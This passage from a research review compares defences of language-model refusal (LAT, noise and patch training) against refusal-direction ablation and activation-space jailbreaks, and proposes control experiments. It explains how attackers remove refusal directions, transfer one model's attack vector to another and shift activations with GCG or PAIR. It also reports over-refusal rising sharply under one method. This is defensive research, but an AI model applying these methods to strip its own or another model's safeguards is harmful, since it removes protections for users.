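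A shorter experiment by Merchan and colleagues, with one pass through a smaller data set, gave the opposite ranking. After the attack removed one direction, the fine-tuned model still refused 98.0% of harmful requests, compared with 87.8% for the model trained with ReFAT's perturbation. Each condition had a single training run, and the attack removed a different direction from each model.

The number of directions an attacker needs also depends on which layers the search covers. Another defence tested trains the model to give harmful and harmless requests similar average activations. Against it, the attacker needed 11 directions when the search left out the last fifth of the layers, but only three when it included them. For the original model, including those layers raised the number from four to more than 20. A defence can therefore appear to spread refusal over more directions when it has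 only moved some of the information to layers that the test leaves out.

It would help to compare the ReFAT model with one trained the same way but with random noise. If the noise-trained model also needed about 12 directions, when the search covered every layer and both models refused equally few harmless requests, then spreading would not require an aimed perturbation. The comparison should also include plain fine-tuning on requests that the original model often fails to refuse, to test the effect of practice fairly.

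### How LAT changes the refusal direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the released model, one with adversarial training on the embeddings, and one with LAT at the fourth layer. Both kinds of training used Casper and colleagues' code. None of the three models was trained with random noise. The paper calls LAT's perturbations "noise" in several places, but they come from a gradient search.

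To find the refusal direction, they paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and computed the difference between each pair's activations at layer 14. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation among these differences. To attack each model, they removed its own refusal direction at every layer and gave it 520 harmful requests.

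| Model | First component | Second component | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

LAT made refusal more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to disperse refusal. Two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the released model. The LAT model also refused least after the attack, but it differed from the released model by only about 1.4 standard errors. The advantage of embedding adversarial training is much clearer.

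The attack vectors differed more than the LAT and released models did. The LAT model's refusal direction was the most effective attack vector against all three models. When Abbas and colleagues attacked every model with the same vector, the LAT model resisted slightly better than the others, though they do not consider this conclusive. Its poor result against its own vector therefore seems to be due more to a stronger vector than to a weaker model. An attacker could train a copy of the released model with LAT and use the copy's vector against the original.

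This is evidence against spreading, at least at layer 14, and it fits smoothing fairly well. The figures are shares of a total, so the first two components' shares can grow because refusal has become more prominent or because everything else has shrunk. If LAT made the activations less sensitive to a request's topic and wording, the difference between harmful and harmless requests would stand out more, and the average would give a cleaner refusal direction. But fine-tuning without any perturbation can also concentrate activations, as in the representational collapse that Aghajanyan and colleagues describe.

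The wording of the refusals is another possible cause. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) trained copies of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to refuse 40 chemistry questions without using perturbations, and varied only the number of different opening words in the refusals. A refusal that always begins with the same word pushes the activations in nearly the same direction for every example. With more varied openings, refusal occupied more directions, and removing one of them did less damage.

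Labunets measures this by stable rank,

$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2},$$

where $s_1$ is the largest singular value. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one line. If Abbas and colleagues calculated their shares in the usual way, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share, which gives about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the released model and 2.3 for embedding adversarial training. The model with the highest stable rank kept the most refusals and the one with the lowest kept the fewest, as Labunets's results predict. Three models are too few to establish the relationship, but they do suggest that differences in the fine-tuning data could produce both the geometry and the robustness.

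A noise-trained model used for comparison would need to be trained on the same refusals as the LAT model and perturbed at the same layer. The most useful measurement is the absolute size of the singular values. If the noise-trained model had the same two large components, and its refusal direction also worked against other models, then LAT's gradient search would not explain either result. If only LAT produced these results, the smoothing effect of generic disturbance would be a poor explanation for them.

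### The vulnerable layer moves

Gu and colleagues' patch training is the only defence here that used random perturbations. After training, the layer where noise most often broke a refusal changed in all six models. It moved only from layer 17 to layer 16 in Llama-3.2-3B, but from 27 to 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and by two to eight layers in the other four models. Five of the six moves were towards earlier layers. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, describes the most vulnerable layer as an unstable property that moves after robustness training.

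Spreading could produce this result if the model had learned to rely on other layers. Smoothing could also produce it if training reduced the damage at the weakest layers, leaving another layer with the highest rate even though that layer's role in refusal hadn't changed. The highest rate fell in every model, so the weakness did not simply move elsewhere at full strength.

Some of the changes in which layer is most vulnerable may be due to chance. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the most vulnerable layer before training tied on success rate with the nearby layers that Gu and colleagues reported, so a tiny change could alter which one came first. The finished Instruct model consists of nine-tenths original weights, yet its most vulnerable layer moved from 17 to 14. Repeating the test on the original model with new random seeds would show how far the most vulnerable layer moves without any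 defence training.

Ordinary fine-tuning can similarly shift the layer and token position where a search finds the refusal direction, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). In a version of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on medical data, adding the original model's refusal direction at the new layer cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, so the direction itself had evidently remained useful. Abbas and colleagues, by contrast, found that layer 14 remained the best place to attack refusal in all three of their models, so LAT did not move it. However, they removed a direction while Gu and colleagues added noise, and the two tests may identify different layers.

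Gu and colleagues already have noise-trained models, so they would need otherwise identical models trained without perturbation and with gradient perturbations. They could then add the original model's refusal direction at each layer of each model and measure how much refusal increases. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar test and finds that all but one of its training methods preserved the original direction's function. The paper also notes that a lack of response is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped using a single direction or started using a different one. Finding a new direction in each model would help distinguish these cases.

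### Separation of harmful and harmless requests

Jailbreaks often make a harmful request look harmless in the model's activations. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, trained models to refuse harmful requests even when part of the harmful-minus-harmless difference had been subtracted from the activations. They subtracted only the coordinates where this difference was most consistent across pairs of requests.

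Yi and colleagues plotted activations before and after training. Requests disguised by five kinds of jailbreak lay close to harmless ones before training and were easier to tell apart from them afterwards. But harmless requests that only sound dangerous also moved, from among the other harmless requests to a region between harmless and harmful ones. This could explain why over-refusal in Llama-3-8B rose from 10.0% to 52.3% before the team added a correction that works while the model is answering. The plots don't measure the separation numerically, and the experiment didn't test training with random noise.

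The result seems to favour closing directions, because the training removed a specific signal and the model learned to recognize harmful requests without it. Yu and colleagues found a reason this signal might matter so much. They collected successful prompts from four jailbreak methods, including GCG and PAIR, and measured how each method shifted the activations at the end of the request. The shifts pointed away from refusal much more consistently than a random baseline, which was the difference between the average activations of two random groups of requests. This baseline is a fairer control than Gaussian noise because it reflects how activations normally vary.

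Yu and colleagues then reset the activations along the refusal direction to their usual value for harmful requests, and the attacks largely stopped working. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. The reset could therefore also block an attack that works in some other way. Applying the same reset to harmless requests and counting the refusals would test this.

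Training on thousands more refusals could also produce the separation that Yi and colleagues observed, because the model may come to treat everything that sounds dangerous as more suspicious, with or without a perturbation. In their tests, another form of refusal training raised over-refusal only to 18.6%, which suggests that the perturbation contributed, but they show no activation plots for that model.

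Classifier accuracy is a poor measure of the separation. Merchan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize harmful requests from activations, and the best layer gave about 99% accuracy in every model, including the untouched one. A better measure is the distance between group averages divided by the spread within groups. The experimenter should calculate it for plain harmful requests, jailbroken ones and dangerous-sounding harmless ones, in the searched model and in its noise-trained and unperturbed twins. If all three models showed the same shift, practice would be the simplest explanation. If only the searched model kept jailbroken requests apart from harmless ones, closing directions would be the more likely explanation.

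Even then, the measurement might reflect something other than refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that refusal involves several directions and that a model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it. Training might make the model better at recognizing harmful requests without changing whether it refuses them.

### Whether random directions affect refusal

If noise training works by smoothing or spreading, noise should help only if it interferes with refusal, as Gu and colleagues' noise often did. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B the attack success rate rose from 22% to 45%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested the opposite intervention, adding a refusal direction,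 with random vectors as a control, and also found that the effect depended on the direction.

These results favour closing directions, but only for small disturbances. Ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions contain about 5% of an activation's length, whereas Gu and colleagues used noise as long as the activation itself.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) comes closer to a noise control for training. It compared training that used an internal feature linked to sycophancy with training that used random features. The random features could improve refusal of direct harmful requests as much as the sycophancy feature did, or more. This suggests that strengthening refusal doesn't require a carefully chosen direction. However, the random features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that extracts directions the model already uses, so they are probably more disruptive than Gaussian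 noise. Direct requests are also an easy test, which plain refusal training can pass.

### Where an attack meets the trained weights

If adversarial training blocks specific directions of attack, an attack on the trained model should interact with the parts of the weights that training changed. One researcher tested this in 2026 on the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. Their training had a slightly different aim from the defences above, teaching each model to keep its activations recognizable to a probe, a simple classifier that detects harmful requests, even when an attacker perturbs the embeddings to fool the probe.

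The training changed only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the original weights. Each adapter matrix responds to only 64 directions in its input, which can have thousands. The researcher attacked the finished models and measured how much of the resulting change in the activations lay within those 64 directions. On average, they contained 0.99 times as much of the change as 64 random directions did. In one of the places with the most overlap, the adapter's directions contained 2.85% of the change, compared with 2.08% for random ones.

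The adapters' outputs to the residual stream were strongly aligned with the direction that the probe reads. The adapters had therefore learned to strengthen the harmfulness signal without responding specially to the attack. This is evidence against the simplest form of the closing-directions explanation, in which the trained weights detect the attack's direction and cancel it. It is consistent with the practice explanation, because ordinary training on the same objective might strengthen the same signal.

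The choice of attacks could also explain the low overlap. The researcher optimized the attacks against the finished models, so the search may have selected changes that the adapters don't respond to. With the longest search, the probes detected none of the 60 attacks tested on each model. The study also had only one trained adapter per model size, and no ordinary or noise-trained adapter for comparison.

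A better test would prepare the attacks against the original model, then measure how much they overlap with adapters trained on searched perturbations, on random noise and on no perturbation. If the overlap were greatest for the adapter trained on searched perturbations, that would mean it had learned something about the attack's direction from them. If the overlap were equal for all three, that would suggest that the adapters' robustness comes from the signal they write, which noise or plain training might strengthen just as well.
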